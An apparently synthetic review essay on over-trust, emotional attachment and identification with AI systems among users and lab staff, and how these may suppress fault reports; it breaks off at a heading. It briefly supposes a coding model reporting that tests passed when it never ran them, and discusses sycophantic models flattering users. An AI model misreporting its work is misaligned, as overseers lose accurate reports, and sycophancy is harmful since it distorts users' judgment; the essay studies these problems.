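# How Users and Developers Come to Over-Trust and Defend the AI Systems They Work With

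## What over-trust is and how it could distort safety work

Over-trust means believing that an AI system is more reliable, or safer, than the evidence warrants. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same error for decades in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Over-trust could distort release decisions at labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lab staff build a model and work with it every day, then help decide whether it is safe enough to release.

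There are good reasons to give developers that job. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this never reaches outsiders, and that the leading labs also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can try. Outside critics therefore start with much less information. But insiders have also spent months working with the model, they work beside the people who made it, and many of them stand to gain if it sells, so their closeness may bias their judgment as well as inform it.

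Over-trust matters more when safety assessments depend on judgment, because a biased reader has more room to influence the conclusion than in a test with a clear pass mark. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold in the company's safety policy for automating AI research. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

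### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. In this account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

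In this scheme, over-trust is a state of mind, while over-reliance is acting on a system's output when the output is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. The crew over-relied on the system, and over-trust is the usual explanation. The opposite failure is also common. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefits the controllers offered.

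People can rely heavily on an AI without trusting it much. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily, and they rarely consulted the human experts they did trust. The AI was easy to reach, and nobody had to know they had asked. A study of students thinking aloud is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern is familiar. An engineer may merge code she has not read because she has a deadline, not because she trusts the model that wrote it. So a lab cannot conclude that its staff over-trust a model because they use it heavily, or that they check its work because they profess scepticism in a survey.

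Calibration is the agreement between a person's stated confidence and how often that person is right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about ninety of them right. Lee and See call trust in a machine well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a stricter condition, that the system's trustworthiness must *cause* the trust. A researcher who thinks a model is safe because she is fond of it fails this condition even if she is right, because her belief would not change if the next model were dangerous.

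### The two error rates

Over-reliance has an opposite, under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and one common way to score them comes down to two conditional probabilities:

- over-reliance rate = P(accept | output wrong)
- under-reliance rate = P(reject | output right)

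Take an invented user who makes 100 decisions with a system that is right 80 times.

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| User rejects | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. Neither figure is visible in the overall acceptance rate of 88%, which looks sensible for a system that is right 80% of the time.

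Accuracy scores can hide the problem too. If this user finds the correct answer each time she rejects a wrong one, she ends with 84 good decisions, while a colleague who accepts everything without looking ends with 80. Their scores differ by only four points, although she catches eight of the twenty errors and the colleague catches none. If the system improves until it is right 98 times in 100, the colleague scores 98. Over-reliance is visible only when the system is wrong, so the better the system, the less its users' results reveal about whether anyone is checking, and the more decisions it takes to find out. This makes over-reliance especially hard to detect in safety work, which is mostly concerned with rare failures.

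The simple table also does not separate reliance from coincidence. It counts a user as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answer on their own first, then see the advice, and then can revise their answer. About half then use the cases where person and system differ to measure how often people who began with the wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often those who began with the right answer keep it despite bad advice.

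Even these two rates fit chatbots and coding assistants poorly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly right, that its influence builds up over many turns, and that many questions have no agreed correct answer. A user may accept the model's framing of a problem but reject its conclusion, which accept-or-reject scores miss. The rates are still useful as definitions because they show that accepting less is not automatically better. A reviewer who rejected everything would have an over-reliance rate of zero but would be useless.

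### Four mechanisms

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment on over-reliance in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when the correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. They brought those attitudes to the task, and someone who works with a model could come to hold a similar attitude, or stop checking its output, in at least four ways.

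Parasocial attachment, or attachment for short, is a felt bond with a figure or system that does not return it as a person would. Joseph Weizenbaum saw people form something like it with ELIZA, his simple 1966 conversation program. Identification means treating a system, or the organisation behind it, as part of oneself or one's own side. Habituation means checking a system less after having used it many times without problems. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

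For example, an engineer has used the same coding model every working day for a year. One afternoon it writes in its summary that all the tests passed, though it never ran them.

Suppose a model makes a false statement, recorded in a log that a developer is supposed to check. If she is habituated, she does not open the log, because the last three hundred were fine, and she never learns what happened. If she is attached to the model, she sees the false statement but is reluctant to report it, as she might be with a colleague having a bad day. If she identifies with the model, the effect may only appear when a stranger posts the same fault online and she finds herself arguing with him. If the company plans to launch the model on Thursday and she owns shares, she may investigate quite thoroughly, feel that she has been diligent, and still conclude through motivated reasoning that the fault was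 a quirk of the test set-up.

None of the four cases produces a bug report, and they look the same from the outside. The model can add to the problem through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. If the engineer asks whether her worry is overblown, a sycophantic model will probably answer yes.

### From a fault to a report

For a fault to reach anyone who can act on it, someone has to notice it, judge it serious, and say so. These steps multiply:

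P(report) = P(notice) × P(judge serious | notice) × P(speak | judged serious)

If, to use made-up numbers, staff notice 60% of serious faults, judge 50% of those to be serious, and report 40% of the ones they judge serious, then out of 100 serious faults they notice 60, judge 30 to be serious and report 12. Of the 88 that go unreported, staff miss 40, see 30 but think they are minor, and believe 18 are serious but keep quiet.

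Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the result, to 0.06. A lab could therefore receive the same six reports per 100 faults because its staff have stopped reading logs, because they explain faults away, or because they are afraid of their managers. The low number of reports alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, and each needs a largely different remedy. Perfect protection for people who speak up would raise the last probability from 0.4 to 1 and the result from 0.12 to 0.30. That would still leave 70 faults in 100 unreported, because people don't report faults they did not notice or did not think important.

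Small biases also compound. If fondness for a model lowers each of the three probabilities by a fifth, which would not look alarming at any single stage, their product falls by almost half, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51.

A lab needs only one employee to report a fault, but having many employees helps less when their chances of reporting it are not independent. If ten people each had an independent 12% chance of reporting a fault, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 72%. Ten colleagues who use the same model, hold the same kind of shares and eat lunch together will tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower.

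### Where these judgments happen in a lab

Some of the work of noticing a system's faults is organised as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, for instance by searching for prompts that get around its safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low, and that results depend on who is on the team and what instructions they get. If closeness to a model changes what a tester thinks of trying, it will also change which faults the lab finds.

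AI labs record their judgments of how serious a risk is in system cards and risk reports. A lab publishes a system card with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests, while a risk report argues how much danger the lab's models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. In an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of their company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other members of staff reviewed the argument, as did METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

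It is still unclear how much outside review helps. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency, but objected that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so "will effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic has since given the power to request outside reviews to the trust that helps oversee it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR went beyond commenting on a lab's own argument and assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

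Speaking is the stage with the fewest tools and procedures. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger in one's own organisation, either internally or to outsiders. Anthropic's staff, for example, have an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the safety policy. Such a channel affects only the third probability in the formula.

### How strong the different kinds of evidence are

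The ideal study would randomly assign lab staff to work closely with a model or to keep away from it, then compare how well the two groups judged its dangers. No lab seems likely to run it. Several other kinds of evidence exist, and they are ordered below by how firmly each can establish causation.

Experiments on users rank first as evidence because random assignment rules out most rival explanations. But in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven of the studies used a simulated AI. Most measured single interactions. Someone who spends half an hour on an unfamiliar task doesn't have time to grow attached to the system or bored with checking it, and has no stake in its success.

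A second source of evidence is usage logs, which record what large numbers of people did over months. This makes them the natural place to look for habituation, but they rarely show why people acted as they did. People who rely heavily on a model may also have differed from other users before they started using it, and outside researchers have limited access to the data.

Staff surveys reach the right population, but they don't rank higher because they ask people to report biases they mostly would not notice if they had them. Surveys are better on the third stage, since someone who kept quiet about a concern usually knows it.

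Analogies from other industries rank fourth. Pilots and ships' officers are trained and have a great deal to lose, and investigators have often worked out in detail what went wrong in their accidents. How far these cases apply to language models depends on how closely the models resemble autopilots, which do not hold conversations or praise the pilot's ideas.

Single cases and testimony come last because they show that something can happen but give little evidence of how often. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that over-reliance made up a sustained share of them over the past decade, but they acknowledge that the known harms from language models are often isolated cases. Former employees who speak publicly are, almost by definition, not typical of former employees.

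This order nearly reverses if the evidence is ranked by how closely it relates to people inside labs. Testimony comes from lab staff, while the cleanest experiments study people outside the labs. A claim about lab staff is therefore better supported when testimony and experiments agree. Public evidence also depends on who publishes. Anthropic appears often because it has released a good deal of its own reasoning and invited some criticism of it, which is not evidence that its staff are more biased than anyone else's.

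## Emotional attachment to chatbots and its effect on trust

Weizenbaum's ELIZA searched the user's input for keywords and turned the user's phrases into questions, roughly as a psychotherapist might, yet people confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The term *ELIZA effect* now means reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify.

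Modern chatbots may produce a longer-lasting ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but persists with a large language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance doesn't show that anyone is there, and may simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. Whoever is right, people have much longer to grow fond of the system if the impression no longer wears off.

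### How attachment forms

Emotional attachment to chatbots seems to start with human-like cues, and tone matters more than ability. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people, mostly students, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini prompted to vary in warmth and competence. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmest version 1.3 points more human-like than the coldest. Competence had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed.

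The user then tells the chatbot something personal, which is easier than telling a friend. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected two weeks of diaries from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. All of them mentioned convenience, and most had fewer social and privacy worries than they would have with a person.

When a user discloses something personal, a responsive reply from the chatbot makes them feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Participants rated the sycophantic AI 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on validation. Another group had said they wanted both far more from friends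 and family than from an AI.

The user then returns to the chatbot. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people talked to an AI every other day. Those who used a sycophantic or neutral one felt slightly more understood over time, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic AI. Neither system remembered earlier conversations, so any change that built up over the three weeks was in the user. These studies test each step separately, so the idea that each step leads to the next is an inference, though a natural one.

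### Trials of attachment

The best evidence that a chatbot's manner *causes* attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

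The researchers wanted to vary how strongly the model courted its users, and to do so in even steps. They took pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one formal, and from these they learned a direction *v* in the model's internal activations. During conversations they added a multiple of that direction at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's usual activation and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model's replies included jokes, simulated emotion and claims of experiences it had never had, while at λ = −1 they were cold and formal. Each participant got one of five doses at random. The table compares participants who got a positive dose with those who got a negative one.

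| Measure (0 to 100) | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance (wanting to consult the AI between sessions, or using its advice) | +2.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |

Liking and attachment moved in different directions over time. The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that relationship-seeking produced one extra such case for every 23 people exposed to it.

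Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, λ = 0.5. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28, fairly close to that peak. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. Overall, they were no more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones.

Increasing the dose made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants encountered. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore be an effect of agreement.

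OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length on ChatGPT itself, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 that combined distress at separation from the chatbot with a feeling of needing it.

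Dependence differed only slightly between the randomly assigned groups. Surprisingly, it was lowest with the expressive voice, the most human-sounding version, at 0.11 points below text. With the neutral voice, it was 0.07 points below text. Dependence was also 0.06 points lower with personal topics than with freely chosen ones. These differences are not purely effects of random assignment, because the analysis holds daily minutes of use constant and people with a voice chatbot chose to talk for longer.

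The better-known result, that heavy users were lonelier and more dependent, is a correlation, because the trial did not assign people to heavy use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and those who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it more dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how a month with ChatGPT compares with a month without it.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. This is the only direct link between trust and attachment in either trial, since Kirk and colleagues report no measure of trust. The link comes from questionnaires given at the end of the month, so dependence may have led to trust, trust may have led to dependence, or people who like AI in general may have given high ratings for both.

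### Attachment, emotional trust and justified confidence

People use "trust" for several attitudes that can occur separately. A user who misses a chatbot is attached to it, though she may still check its arithmetic. If she also feels that it means well and is safe to confide in, she has emotional trust. Neither attitude gives her justified confidence, which requires evidence that the chatbot's answers are right.

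The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that several psychologists use, has separate scales for moral trust, with items such as "truthful" and "has goodwill", and performance trust, with items such as "dependable" and "capable". Neither scale measures whether the trust is justified. If attachment causes over-trust, affection must somehow raise people's estimate of what the system can do.

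In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth raised trust only a little. Moving from the coldest to the warmest version added 0.6 points to trust on a seven-point scale, while moving from the least to the most competent added 2.3. In a separate test of empathy with 57 people, versions that seemed to share the user's feelings came across as more human but were no more trusted. Participants gave their ratings after only two exchanges, though, which is too soon for much of a bond to form.

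After a month, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study still rated the warm models no more helpful than the cold ones. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that attachment makes people overestimate a system's abilities. However, helpfulness ratings measure trust only roughly, and the conversations were about personal wellbeing or politics, where users seldom discover that an answer was wrong.

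Attachment may affect what people do more than what they believe. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' longer experiment, users of the sycophantic AI became more inclined than users of the neutral one to ask the AI for personal advice, relative to friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for over half of this difference, while greater certainty did not explain it. When another 500 people tried three unlabelled AIs, 55% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who picked an AI that challenged them were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

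Users of the sycophantic AI also reported stronger intentions to act on what it told them. A person could therefore over-rely on a chatbot she likes without over-trusting it, like the students in the previous section who relied on answers they distrusted.

### Trust after errors

Attachment might do harm by sustaining users' trust after a system starts to fail. The classic evidence, which predates modern chatbots, comes from three experiments in *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). People received advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human, and the advice slowly became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the errors increased, especially when the task was uncertain. The differences largely disappeared once the advisers made human-like attempts to repair trust. This last result may matter most today, because a chatbot can apologise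 fluently even without a face.

The finding has not replicated well. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), 60 people guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little sign that human likeness protected trust in any of them. The sample was too small to rule out a small effect.

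Other experiments suggest that appearance matters less than both what the system communicates and people's general willingness to defer. The title of one study, on identifying ships through a simulated periscope, summarizes its result: *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. On this account, a shrugging cartoon character on a car's display might help the driver because it communicates the system's uncertainty.

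In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from robots. They often changed their minds when a robot disagreed, although it had introduced itself as fallible and its advice was random. People trusted the robots modestly more when they acted human-like, but deferred to them a great deal even when they didn't.

Forgiving a chatbot may be different from trusting it, since a user can forgive an error without expecting the next answer to be right. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites research in which customers more readily forgave a human-like chatbot for a service failure. Users who forgive errors may be less likely to complain, which would make faults harder to find for developers who rely on complaints.

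### Agreement and trust

Agreement has clearer effects on trust than human likeness does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people online had judged them in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the majority. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot.

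The flattered participants became surer they were right, less willing to apologise and more trusting of the AI. In the live chats and in the imagined disputes where the researchers varied the tone of the reply, performance trust was 6 to 8% higher and moral trust was 6 to 9% higher. People were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again. In the imagined disputes, the higher trust looks like over-trust in the strict sense, because participants rated the adviser as more capable when it agreed with them against the consensus.

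A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on people's judgments of the dispute. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less but were just as influenced by it.

The trust result is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral condition. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues instructed the unsycophantic chatbot in the live study to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Flattery may have increased people's trust, or they may just have disliked being condemned.

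A later study suggests that users' dislike of objectivity affects their trust more than extra flattery does. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants held short discussions with an objective AI, an ordinary baseline version, or one of two sycophantic versions. Average trust was 4.3 out of 5 for the baseline, higher than for either sycophantic version, and 3.7 for the objective AI. However, the baseline may itself have been fairly flattering, since ordinary models often side with their users.

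Flattery can also backfire when people notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement combined with a very friendly manner lowered trust, because users found it fake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that many users found absurdly flattering. Milder agreement is probably more harmful to users' judgment because it is harder to notice.

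Sycophantic AI can mislead even a user whose opinion of the AI never changes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people became more confident in their guesses when an AI gave them information selected to fit those guesses, but they got no closer to the truth. A developer who asks a model about her theory of a bug could likewise come to trust the theory too much, even if she doesn't trust the model too much.

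### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov et al., 2026) argues that this text invites people to defer to the system. Phrases such as "on reflection" sound like a person thinking, so users treat the system as something that can reason. They defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do. The ability to reason is not enough by itself, since most people can reason and few of us would let a stranger work out a drug dose.

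The steps are a poor basis for that belief because they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and they call the evidence for growing deference anecdotal. Their argument is still relevant to labs, where researchers read these steps to check on their models. The steps can reveal real problems, but a researcher who reads them all day may also come to feel that she knows how the model thinks.

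### What attached users know, and what they gain

Many people who are fond of a chatbot know what it is. The 24 regular users whom Volpato and colleagues studied based their trust partly on a fairly nuanced idea of how the AI worked and on knowing that they controlled the conversation. But the AI's personal, positive language seemed to make it harder for them to remember they were talking to a machine. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had talked to an AI for weeks still saw it, on average, as more of a tool than a friend. The users who protested under the hashtag #Keep4o when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could want it back without believing it was infallible.

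Attachment can also be good for people. Volpato and colleagues summarise earlier interviews in which users described AI companions as a positive influence on their lives, although some complained that the empathy felt inauthentic or that an update had changed the system's behaviour. They also cite a study in which people with severe social anxiety trusted AI because it seemed not to judge them, while those with milder anxiety were put off by its inaccuracy and poor memory.

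The experimental evidence for lasting benefits is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but after four weeks there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. Still, a better mood has some value, and enjoying conversations with a chatbot doesn't in itself mean that a person is mistaken about it.

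### Attachment among developers

None of these studies measured attachment among AI developers. The participants were students, paid online volunteers and members of the general public, and most of them discussed their own lives or politics rather than work.

Developers differ from users in ways that could make them more or less prone to attachment. They know how the systems work, but Weizenbaum's secretary also knew something about how ELIZA worked, so such knowledge may not prevent attachment. Freire and colleagues note that experts also talk about AI systems as if the systems had intentions. This is weak evidence of attachment, since "the model wants to finish the task" is often convenient shorthand.

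Developers also spend far more than ten minutes a day with their models. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm model made people a little more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect, so short experiments may underestimate the effects of long exposure. On the other hand, developers constantly see the model fail and rarely discuss their personal lives with it. But working on impersonal subjects may not protect them. Among the people Fang and colleagues studied, longer daily use was associated with a steeper rise in emotional dependence when the topics were non-personal than when people chose their own.

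To see whether attachment affects trust, a lab could ask its staff each week whether the model feels more like a tool or a friend, as Kirk and colleagues asked their participants, and compare the answers with the faults each person reports. This would cost less than running another trial.

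## Identifying with a system and defending it

Someone who identifies with a chatbot will mind when other people criticise it, because the criticism seems to be partly about them, whereas someone who is only fond of it may not. People can come to identify with a system by putting work into it, or by belonging to a group that regards it as its own. Lab staff do both as part of their jobs, and users do both on a smaller scale.

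### Effort and ownership

The best-known experiments on effort involved furniture and folded paper. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely asked some participants to assemble an IKEA storage box and let others inspect a preassembled one. Both groups then made bids that could cost them real money. The builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents.

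In another experiment, people folded origami and bid about 23 cents for their own work. Other people valued that work at about 5 cents and bid 27 cents for origami by experts, so the folders priced their amateur efforts almost as high as others priced expert ones. The folders also expected everyone else to agree with them. That expectation is the part of the result most like over-trust, because it is a false belief about the object, not only fondness for it.

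The extra value depended on finishing the job. People who had to stop before the last steps bid much less for their box than people who completed it, and the effect disappeared when participants built something and then took it apart. If the same holds in labs, staff will overvalue a model they have released more than one they abandoned halfway through training. A tester who has spent a month finding a way past a model's safeguards may also overvalue that discovery, so effort won't always bias people in the model's favour. A large AI model is very different from a storage box, though, and hundreds of people share the work of making it. The experiments don't show whether the effect grows or shrinks when a person has made only a small part of the whole.

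Gerald Weinberg described a similar problem among programmers in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). He argued that many programmers see a program as an extension of themselves, so they set out to prove it correct and overlook errors that are glaring to anyone else. His remedy was "egoless programming", in which colleagues routinely read one another's code and treat a bug as a fact about the program, not a cause for shame. In one of his examples, a colleague found seventeen bugs in thirteen of a programmer's statements, and the programmer went round the office telling people about it as a good joke. Weinberg relied on anecdotes and experience rather than experiments, but many software teams now require a second person to review code before they accept it.

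Developers can identify with a language model because labs deliberately write much of its character. The attachment is still odd, since nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line and a developer can blame a fault on the training data. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a staff writer at *The New Yorker* who spent months reporting inside Anthropic, described the company's work on character in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). When users took to the personality of its model, Claude, Anthropic hired whole teams, including a philosopher, to cultivate it. Anyone who calls Claude preachy is therefore criticising those people's work.

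AI may be weakening the bond between programmers and their code that Weinberg described. One Anthropic engineer told Lewis-Kraus that the share of code he wrote himself had fallen from 100% to zero in six months. A programmer should find it easier to be objective about code that a machine wrote. But several engineers still designed the software and saw themselves as managing a team of AIs, and managers can be protective of their teams.

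Users put work into AI systems when they write standing instructions for a chatbot or give it a persona. An experiment with a much simpler system suggests that having even a little control over a system makes people think better of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores with help from a statistical model. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts slightly were much more likely to use it than those who could not change them. They were also more likely to believe afterwards that the model was better at forecasting than they were. They were right, so their extra confidence in the model improved their forecasts. But being able to adjust a bad model could also raise people's confidence in it, since the control was what changed participants' minds.

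### When criticism of a system feels personal

Research on brands gives the clearest evidence that people defend things they identify with to protect themselves. In *The Effects of Self-Brand Connections on Responses to Brand Failure*, Shirley Cheng, Tiffany White and Lan Chaplin (2012) showed people negative information about brands. Those who felt closely connected to a brand reported lower self-esteem afterwards, as if they had failed at something themselves, but still rated the brand favourably. When they also did an unrelated exercise that affirmed their own worth, they lowered their ratings as much as everyone else, so they had evidently understood the criticism all along.

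This differs from the IKEA effect because the participants had not made anything. It also suggests a test for labs. Researchers could show staff the same faulty transcript, labelled as either their own model's or a rival's, and ask how serious the fault was. If staff were more lenient when the transcript carried their own model's name, identification would be a plausible reason.

A few users describe a connection to a model that is stronger than brand loyalty. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts a funeral that about 200 people held in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025, after Anthropic shut off its Claude 3 models. "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet," one mourner said in a eulogy. The evening ended with a ritual to resurrect the model, so it is hard to know how serious the attendees were. A much larger protest began the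 following week, and those protesters were clearly serious.

### The #Keep4o protest

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, and users on X posted under the hashtag #Keep4o. Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. As Platformer reports, he wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

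*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the protest. Lai collected every English-language post on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August, excluding advertisements and duplicates, for a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten overlapping codes, such as companionship or productivity, applied to it. At least one code applied to 41% of the posts.

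Lai groups the codes into two themes. About 27% of all posts expressed relational attachment, a bond with GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built it into their work. About 6% expressed both. One user who had named the model wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called the sudden loss a huge blow.

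The 13% figure probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, under 4%, received the code for productivity, and only one received the code for relying on the model to make decisions. The codebook also counts feeling validated and understood as instrumental, though this sounds more like attachment. The most common code, on 33% of posts, was for treating the model as more than a tool. The codebook lists this code under relationships, yet it covers more posts than the whole relational theme is supposed to, so the shares are best treated as rough.

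Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a public campaign, and suggests that the loss of choice was a reason. Lai used a computer search to score each post by how strongly it described losing a choice, then to look for two kinds of protest: demands about rights and consent, and expressions of grief or betrayal.

| How the post described losing a choice | Posts | Demands about rights | Grief or betrayal |
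|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion ("forced", "imposed") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that talked about coercion were more likely to make demands about rights, but not more likely to express grief. Lai reads this as reactance, the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom. The jump in the last row comes from only 31 posts, and the search missed most of the posts in which human readers saw a complaint about lost choice. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who use the word "forced" may be people who argue about rights anyway.

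The #Keep4o hashtag is a poor guide to how users in general felt, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to post under it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. The ten busiest accounts in Lai's sample wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79, so the percentages measure shares of posts rather than of users. The posts were also attempts to change a decision, with 39% of the replies in the sample addressed to Altman, and users may have expressed more grief in public than they felt in private. The mood also varied by language. In the first days, Japanese posts were mostly about loss, while English posts included more anger, commentary and jokes.

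Even so, the posts show what group identification with a model looks like. One user thanked OpenAI for restoring GPT-4o and wrote "We are a family". Another asked people not to hate GPT-5, saying it wasn't the model's fault that OpenAI was greedy. These users sided with the model against the company that made it. For lab staff, though, the model and the company are usually on the same side, so a person who defends one will tend to defend the other.

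### The protesters' case

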